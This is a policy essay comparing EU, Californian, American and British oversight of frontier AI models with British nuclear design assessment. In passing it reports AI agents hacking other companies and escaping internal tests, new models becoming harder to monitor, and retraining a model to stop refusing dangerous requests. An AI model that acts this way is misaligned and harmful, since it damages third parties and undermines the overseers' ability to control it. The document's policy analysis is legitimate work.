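The developer still has to assess the model and explain to the AI Office why the comparison is justified, but it doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. If the model qualifies on every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates.

A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model could qualify fairly easily. Fable 5.2 is much better at programming than Fable 5.1, so it probably couldn't qualify on cyberattack risk through a comparison of the two.

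The benchmarks check abilities better than behaviour. The third condition covers behaviour, but only differences the developer knows about, so it is easier to meet for a company that tests less.

The earlier model may not have had a full assessment either. A model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can serve as the reference if the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The Code also leaves unclear whether a model that qualified by comparison can become the reference for the next one. If it can, small increases in risk could build up, which the American rules for medical devices guard against.

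If the earlier model turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped. At the rate Anthropic released versions of Fable in 2026, a developer could replace the model in question twice in that time.

### When another company changes the model

Businesses often retrain other developers' models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, such a business becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change is significant. The indicator of a significant change is that the retraining uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional. A business that crosses that threshold with a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and take on the same safety duties as the original developer.

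Suppose a developer used 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model on 30 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The threshold for another company that trains the model further would be a third of that computation, or 10²⁶ operations. For a model of fixed size, computation is roughly proportional to the amount of text, so the company would cross the threshold after about 10 trillion tokens.

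| What the other company does | Share of original computation | New provider? | Likely change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains the model on 30 million tokens of examples that teach it to stop refusing dangerous requests | 0.0001% | No | Large |
| Trains it on 12 trillion tokens, mostly to improve its translations | 40% | Yes | Perhaps small |
| Connects it to a business's passwords and payment system | None | No | Large |

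Computation measures how much training a company did, but not what the model learned from it. The first company could repeat its training more than 300,000 times before it reached the threshold, and the last company did no training.

The Commission reasons that so much training will probably change a model in ways its original developer could not have foreseen. The rule also lets small firms, such as a shop that retrains a model on its product catalogue, be confident that they haven't become providers. The Commission accepts that few companies now cross the threshold, and it may change the test.

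For changes below the threshold, the Code relies on the original developer, whose safeguards must adequately withstand attempts to remove them by retraining. A developer can check what customers are training the model to do if they retrain it through the developer's own servers, but not once it has published the weights.

Developers often keep secret how much computation the original training took. If a company changing a model can't find or estimate the figure, it uses a third of the 10²⁵ threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. In the example, this is one-thirtieth of the threshold that would apply if the figure were known. A company that used 5 × 10²⁴ operations to change the model would become a provider if it couldn't find or estimate the original figure, but not if the developer had published it.

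### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). It can now demand information, test models, require a developer to reduce a risk and have a model recalled from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can evaluate models before release (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026), but developers don't have to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model.

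Shortly before enforcement began, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the law firm Cooley dates to 27 July 2026. The amendment postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 and, for systems built into regulated products, to August 2028. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it didn't roll back any rules already in force. If so, the duties on general-purpose models remain in place. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the AI Office now has sole oversight of products that a company builds on its own model, so it can examine both a developer's model and its chatbot. This rule doesn't cover products that other companies build on the same model.

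The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked other companies, and that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied. Many of the incidents happened during testing, before the developer had put the model on the market. The Commission's guidelines count some internal use as putting a model on the market, for instance if the company needs the model to provide a service to others, but testing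 doesn't obviously qualify.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more details on the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Brussels has only 36 staff in its evaluation unit, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), although Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) called it the world's top AI regulator. ONR used more than 36 inspectors for the detailed assessment of the HPR1000 reactor design alone.

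### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, counting later training as well as pretraining.

A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. It can do so on the day of release. The report gives basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how much third-party evaluators were involved. The developer can include all this in a system card, which the largest companies already write.

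The law also covers some risks before release by requiring large developers to regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risks from their own use of their models. They must also publish a safety framework and explain any material change to it within 30 days. Developers of any size must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, including for false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This is far less than the EU's maximum fine and small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

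SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". Long further training that makes a model much better at hacking would presumably count. Weakening a filter might not, because that would make the product more dangerous without changing the model itself. The developer first judges whether a change counts, and the state may never learn of a change that the developer considered minor. Still, a company that already publishes a long system card with each model has little to gain from avoiding another report.

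*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study led by Scott Singer, examines how California should implement SB 53. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the results, and public bodies check their claims. The state still has to decide which companies the law covers, how detailed their frameworks must be and how to sort incident reports. The study also recommends that California strengthen independent evaluation, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

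One of the study's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Another writer now works at California's Office of Emergency Services. The state and the companies are recruiting from the same small group of experts, and a regulator that approved models would have to do the same.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, finds that all three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of these duties requires a company to wait for a state's approval.

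### Comparison with a reactor's design reference

| | British reactor assessment | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company identifies | A frozen list of documents that defines the design | The model, its versions and the evidence about them | The model or modified version it is deploying |
| Who decides whether a change is significant | The vendor, under a system that ONR inspects | The developer, though the AI Office can ask questions | The developer |
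| Who checks independently | ONR | Evaluators chosen by the developer, and the AI Office if it decides to | Nobody has to, but large developers must disclose any outside evaluation |
| What has to wait | Safety-related construction, until ONR gives permission under the site licence | Release, until the developer has assessed the model | Release, until the developer has published its report |

The design reference is the most exact of the three. The Code requires a description of each version and a record of changes to the report, but no fingerprint of the weights. Without one, an inspector who found a discrepancy might not be able to tell whether the company had tested the wrong version or changed the model later. The AI Office could easily solve this by asking for a fingerprint with every set of test results.

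All three systems let companies classify their own changes, but only ONR routinely checks how well they do it. The AI Office can investigate a developer's judgement, but doesn't have to do so before the developer acts on it.

The Code's rules on outside evaluators are stricter than much of current practice. Evaluators must not depend financially on the developer, and Samwald and colleagues suggest giving them at least 20 business days for most evaluations, twice as long as METR had with Mythos 5.1. But the developer chooses the evaluators, and if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, it can go ahead without them as long as it allows for the extra uncertainty.

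### Whether reporting is enough

Bailey argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Reporting suits the pace of AI development in 2026 better than a long review would. A developer can prepare its report while it finishes the model, and a regulator that is still reading one report doesn't hold up the next release. The Code also requires "state-of-the-art" tests instead of naming particular ones, so the standard can rise without a new law.

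The main objection is that the developer decides whether its own model is safe enough. Under the Code, the developer sets the levels of risk it will accept, assesses the model and promises to proceed only if the model meets the developer's criteria. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can apply such criteria against its own interests. But a company that badly wanted to release a model could relax them first. It would have to explain the change and send the AI Office its new framework within five business days, but it would not need the office's agreement.

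Uuk describes a November 2026 open letter to EU leaders from three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, including Stuart Russell. The signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those claims, including how much computation a company used and how its models performed in tests. They also want the Commission to be ready to go beyond information requests and use its powers to test models, remove them from the market and impose fines.

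Those powers would make false or careless reports riskier for a developer, but the Commission would often use them after the release. A recall could then cut off access to a model on the company's own servers, but not to published weights.

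## Review before release in the United States and Britain

The American and British governments both test some frontier models before release, but only if the developer agrees. Neither testing scheme empowers the government to keep a model off the market if it does badly in the tests. GDA is also voluntary and has no legal force, but a company that wants to build a reactor in Britain needs a licence whether or not its design has been through GDA.

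### The American order of June 2026

In early May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it evaluate their models before release. AI Law Wiki's *CAISI Agreements Expand to Google, Microsoft, xAI* (2026) reports that some of the work could take place in classified settings. The announcement disappeared from the web within days. A source quoted in Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) said CAISI's staff had been told to take it down but not why.

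The White House was drafting an executive order at the same time. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, the May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, while some in the industry wanted 14. President Trump declined to sign it on 21 May and cancelled an event with technology executives. He told reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (PBS's *Trump signs executive order*). The version he signed on 2 June allows 30 days.

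The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) lets a developer ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified set of tests. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The 30 days come before the partners get the model, which could be earlier than the public release that news reports usually cite.

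The order mentions only tests of advanced cyber capabilities. A model that was unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon, or that often misled its users, would not reach the threshold for either reason. The order sets no fee and depends on money Congress has already appropriated, so taxpayers pay for the government's work.

Trump also stated that nothing in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Therefore, even if officials concluded that a model was dangerous, they would have no power under the order to delay its release.

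### A rulebook that few people have read

The order gave officials 60 days to design the detailed framework. The framework was reportedly nearly complete in late July (Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*), and an official confirmed on 3 August that it was finished (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The tests and the threshold are classified. The White House has also kept the framework private, although it is unclassified (Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*). An official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said that being unclassified did not mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone".

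On 4 August, White House staff showed the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The staff did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies have largely been working from memory. The public knows only what people briefed on the meetings have told reporters.

According to those people, the framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework defines neither phrase. One person involved told Axios that the definition of a covered model amounted to the government saying "you know what I mean". Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review, with no single office in charge. They would keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who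 used it. A month later, people involved still did not know how to approach the government or who would review their models.

Officials asked companies to submit versions as close to release as possible. The government would then be testing nearly the same model that customers get, which avoids a problem with METR's early look at Mythos 5.2. But this leaves little time to correct a serious fault, and by then employees may have been using the model for months.

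The framework may deal with internal use in another way, since it would reportedly limit employees' access to the model during the 30 days. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If that is right, the review would also pause internal use, but this would be a weak restriction because a developer could avoid it by not submitting the model.

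Thirty days is about two-fifths of the average gap between Fable versions in 2026. At Google's release rate that autumn, officials would have had about two of its models under review at any time if the framework had covered them all. In a review this short, officials could find out whether a model is good at hacking but could not examine much of the developer's reasoning about safety. Nobody has reported that officials ask for a safety case under the framework.

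None of the reported terms lets officials refuse or postpone a release. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* predicted that the new reviews would resemble those already under way, in which the government gives its findings to the developer, which decides how to respond.

The American government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. A developer that knew the exact tests could train its model to do well on them, and a hostile state could learn what worries American officials. ONR also withholds sensitive security information about reactors, but it publishes who reviews a design, what the steps are, what each outcome means and why it reached its decision. None of that would help an attacker. Unless the American government publishes the equivalent information about its own reviews, a customer cannot tell what it means when a developer announces that the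 government has reviewed its model.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. The campaign group Protect Democracy has sued to obtain it under freedom of information law, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after a meeting with Trump. They promised independent audits, controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and a board-level committee to review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce the agreement.

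### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several stronger schemes, but none had become law by November. Duball said in September that Congress was at an impasse and that Trump opposed federal legislation.

The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that has attracted the most attention, mainly requires disclosure. According to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. A developer that also has $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to register, publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year. The bill includes an emergency authority but no general requirement to wait for approval.

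The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines the risks that count fairly narrowly. It excludes risks from information that people could already get in similar form from a source other than an AI model. A developer would not have to count a recipe its chatbot copied from a public website, but presumably would have to count help in making the recipe work.

Senate negotiators considered going further, with a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The power to block differs from approval regulation because a model could go on sale unless the government acted. Officials would have to learn about the danger early enough to act, so the power would be much more useful if developers also had to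 submit their models for review.

Campaigners objected to the last part of that bargain. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for binding standards written by the government, compulsory independent audits, and examination of models before companies use them internally or release them. They also wanted states to remain free to add stricter rules. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own principles in October, which included a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

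Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced an older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy, which runs America's nuclear weapons laboratories, and forbid developers of the most advanced systems to deploy them without taking part. A developer that broke the rule would pay at least $1 million a day. Developers would also have to hand over material such as code and weights on request, but a model would not need a good result to be deployed. The energy secretary would use the programme's findings to draw up a plan for permanent regulation.

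### Hazard levels and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a November 2026 outline for legislation that names no author, borrows directly from nuclear regulation. It would sort models into hazard levels and require safeguards for each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The national standards institute, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to publish them.

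The U.S. Energy Department sorts its nuclear facilities by how far the harm from an accident could spread: beyond the site, across it, or only in the immediate area. It can estimate this largely from the amount of radioactive material in a building. An AI agency would have no comparable measure, because the computation used in training is only a rough guide to danger. It would have to assign hazard levels to models mostly from tests, and raise a model's level if someone found a way to make it more capable. A model might also need different levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

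The framework would place a team of federal examiners inside each leading company, with full access to its premises and models. They would review safeguards while the company was still building a model. The precedents are federal examiners at large banks and inspectors at nuclear power plants. OpenAI chose the assessors in its pilot, but these examiners would answer to the government.

Examiners who arrive during training could have caught some of the problems of July 2026 that a review at release would miss, such as gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. The outline does not specify what happens if an examiner and a company disagree. It calls for "real consequences", but sets out penalties only for defence contractors that conceal risks or misrepresent their systems. To work like a nuclear hold point, it would need a rule that training or release stops until the examiners are satisfied.

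### Testing by agreement in Britain

Britain has no law on frontier AI either. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), records that the government has not introduced such a law. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave the government powers to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but it had not used them by October.

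The AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore tests models by agreement with their developers. It has often had good access, as in its tests of Mythos 5 and 5.2. It can publish findings and warn ministers, but it cannot require a company to hand over a model or withhold one from release.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined this arrangement in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. The committee praised AISI's work but noted that AISI is "not a regulator". It warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

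The committee found ten gaps in the British system. Four of them are at the centre of any scheme for approving models:

- **Access.** No law entitles the government to examine a model. ONR has no such right over a reactor design in GDA either, but it can refuse to issue a DAC if the vendor withholds documents.
- **Verification.** Nobody independent has to check what a developer claims about safety.
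- **Evidence before release.** A developer does not have to produce evidence that its model is safe before selling it.
- **Power to stop.** The government cannot restrict or halt the deployment of a model that it considers dangerous.

According to the committee, Britain also has no agreed definition of acceptable risk and no compulsory incident reporting. Controls on training and internal use are insufficient, as are safeguards for irreversible releases. The remaining gaps are in liability and whistleblower protection.

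These gaps depend on one another. Access is of limited use until the government decides how much risk is too much, because AISI would have no standard for judging its results. A power to stop a release is hard to use fairly without verified evidence. If Parliament gave AISI only the power to require testing, AISI could find a serious fault in a model and still be unable to stop the developer from releasing it.

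The committee suggested combining targeted laws, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It also wanted ministers, accountable to Parliament, to decide what risks society should accept, and it did not propose copying nuclear licensing.

### The business secretary's objection

On 30 November, within weeks of the report, Andy Burnham, the prime minister, called for international agreement that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risk. He offered AISI's help with evaluations and asked companies to be transparent, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), but he did not announce a law requiring this.

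Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected such a law on 6 December. He told the BBC that Britain might take a legal step and find it had "lost access to the frontier models". He said no country could pass such a law alone, and that legally requiring independent tests before release would be counter-productive. Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, adds that officials fear AISI would lose its early access to American tools if Britain created a new regulator.

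One fear is that British companies and public services might lose the use of a model, and the other is that AISI might lose the chance to study it before release. The second is more plausible, because a developer gives up no sales by ending a voluntary arrangement with AISI, and might do so if test results could later become grounds for a penalty. AISI's early access is valuable to Britain because a warning about a new model's hacking ability gives other organisations time to prepare.

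Leaving the British market would cost a developer more, because it would lose paying customers to any rival that stayed. The EU provides some evidence that developers would stay, since it has imposed binding duties on them and still has access to frontier AI. But the EU is a much larger market than Britain, and it doesn't make developers wait for permission. A British law that delayed every release by several months might lead some companies to launch in Britain last, which would harm Britain even if none of them left.

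Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is right about the legal power, but Reynolds may be right about the drawbacks of using it. Those drawbacks would depend on how long the review took and how much it cost, so a two-week check with a legal power to block release would be much less risky than a British AI review modelled on GDA.

### What stands behind a voluntary review

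The American and British schemes both lack several things that GDA has:

| | GDA | American voluntary framework | AISI testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | The vendor applies and a minister agrees | The developer chooses to submit a closed model | The developer agrees to give access |
| Payer | The vendor | Taxpayers, since the order sets no fee | Taxpayers |
| Evidence | A safety case, which ONR samples | The model, close to release, with classified tests of its cyber capabilities | AISI's own tests of the model |
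| Publication | Guidance, regulatory concerns, assessment reports and decisions | The order, but neither the framework nor the threshold | Some findings |
| Outcome | A DAC, a statement or a refusal | Advice to the developer and a choice of early partners | Findings for the developer and ministers |
| Power to stop | None in GDA, but ONR can withhold permission to build under the site licence | None in the order | None |

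GDA's lack of legal force matters little because, as the last row shows, a vendor that skips it only postpones ONR's questions, which somebody must answer before pouring safety-related concrete. An AI developer, however, can avoid such questions altogether by skipping a voluntary review.

A compulsory check just before release gives developers more reason to volunteer for an early review. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the early review will find a serious fault, and that repairing it would delay the product by six weeks. Without the compulsory check, volunteering adds 1.2 weeks of delay on average and staying out adds none. This difference grows with the chance of a fault, so the developers who most expect one have the least reason to volunteer. Now suppose a compulsory check would find the same fault just before release, when repairing it would take 12 weeks. Staying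 out then adds 2.4 weeks on average, twice the delay from volunteering. These figures are invented, and a developer may have other reasons to take part, such as avoiding a public disaster.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice supports this argument, because companies sign it partly to comply with an Act that binds them anyway.

The American framework may be less voluntary than it looks. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, calls it a "de facto licensing regime". The export-control directive that reportedly led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June shows that the government can get a model suspended without a licensing law. The government is also an important customer. Companies have a reason to accept a review if they think refusing could cause them trouble elsewhere.

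This kind of pressure is a poor replacement for a licence. An operator can read the conditions of a nuclear site licence, find out what evidence ONR wants at a hold point and challenge a decision. A developer that fears an unstated penalty doesn't know which test result would trigger it, and the government could penalise one company and spare another for political reasons. Informal pressure might get developers to agree to a review and still leave everyone unsure what happens when a model fails.

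Apart from the licence, ONR's promise not to reassess what it has accepted gives companies a reason to enter GDA. Neither AI scheme can offer a comparable reward, because there is no later assessment to shorten. A government without a licensing law could offer something else, such as faster approval for government contracts, but that would appeal most to companies that already wanted to sell to the government.

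### Models from abroad and models anyone can download

A reactor with a British site licence has to be in Britain. EDF is a French company, but ONR can send inspectors to Hinkley Point C and stop work there. An AI developer, however, can serve British customers from a data centre in Texas, and most leading developers are based in the United States or China. The committee acknowledged that these developers are beyond Britain's "jurisdictional reach".

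Byrne's approach of regulating sales would still cover a lot. A company that sells to British businesses has contracts and income in Britain, so a regulator could fine it or order it to stop selling a model there. The regulator could not control what the company did with the model at home. A British sales licence would not have applied to OpenAI's internal tests in July, although the models that escaped from those tests could have attacked British computers as easily as American ones.

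Britain could instead regulate the organisations that use AI, much as the nuclear site licence binds a reactor's operator and not its foreign designer. For example, a law might forbid electricity networks and hospitals from giving an AI agent control of important systems unless AISI had examined the model. Developers that wanted those customers would then have a reason to volunteer for testing. The law would protect the services it covered from faults in the AI they use, but not from attackers using other AI systems.

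The United States is in a stronger position because it has legal authority over most of the leading Western developers. A federal law could require permission for training and internal use as well as for sales. It could not impose the same requirement on Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot AI in China, whose models are close behind the best American ones.

Countries could share the work, as nuclear regulators increasingly do. But ONR can rely on a foreign assessment only if it can see how the other regulator reached its conclusions, and America's tests are classified. It is unclear whether foreign governments can qualify as "trusted partners". Burnham wants an agreement on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain will need the support of both the United States and China.

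Published weights are harder to control than a foreign service. A regulator could forbid British companies to host a published model, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. Any review would therefore have to happen before publication, in the developer's country.

The American framework excludes open models and, according to Axios, explicitly avoids restricting them after their release. The exclusion spares smaller American developers a burden that their Chinese competitors do not face, although some of the American developers worry that customers will prefer closed models with apparent government approval. It also leaves the government with no agreed way to examine open models, which nobody can withdraw after release, even though it examines closed models, which their developers could withdraw later.
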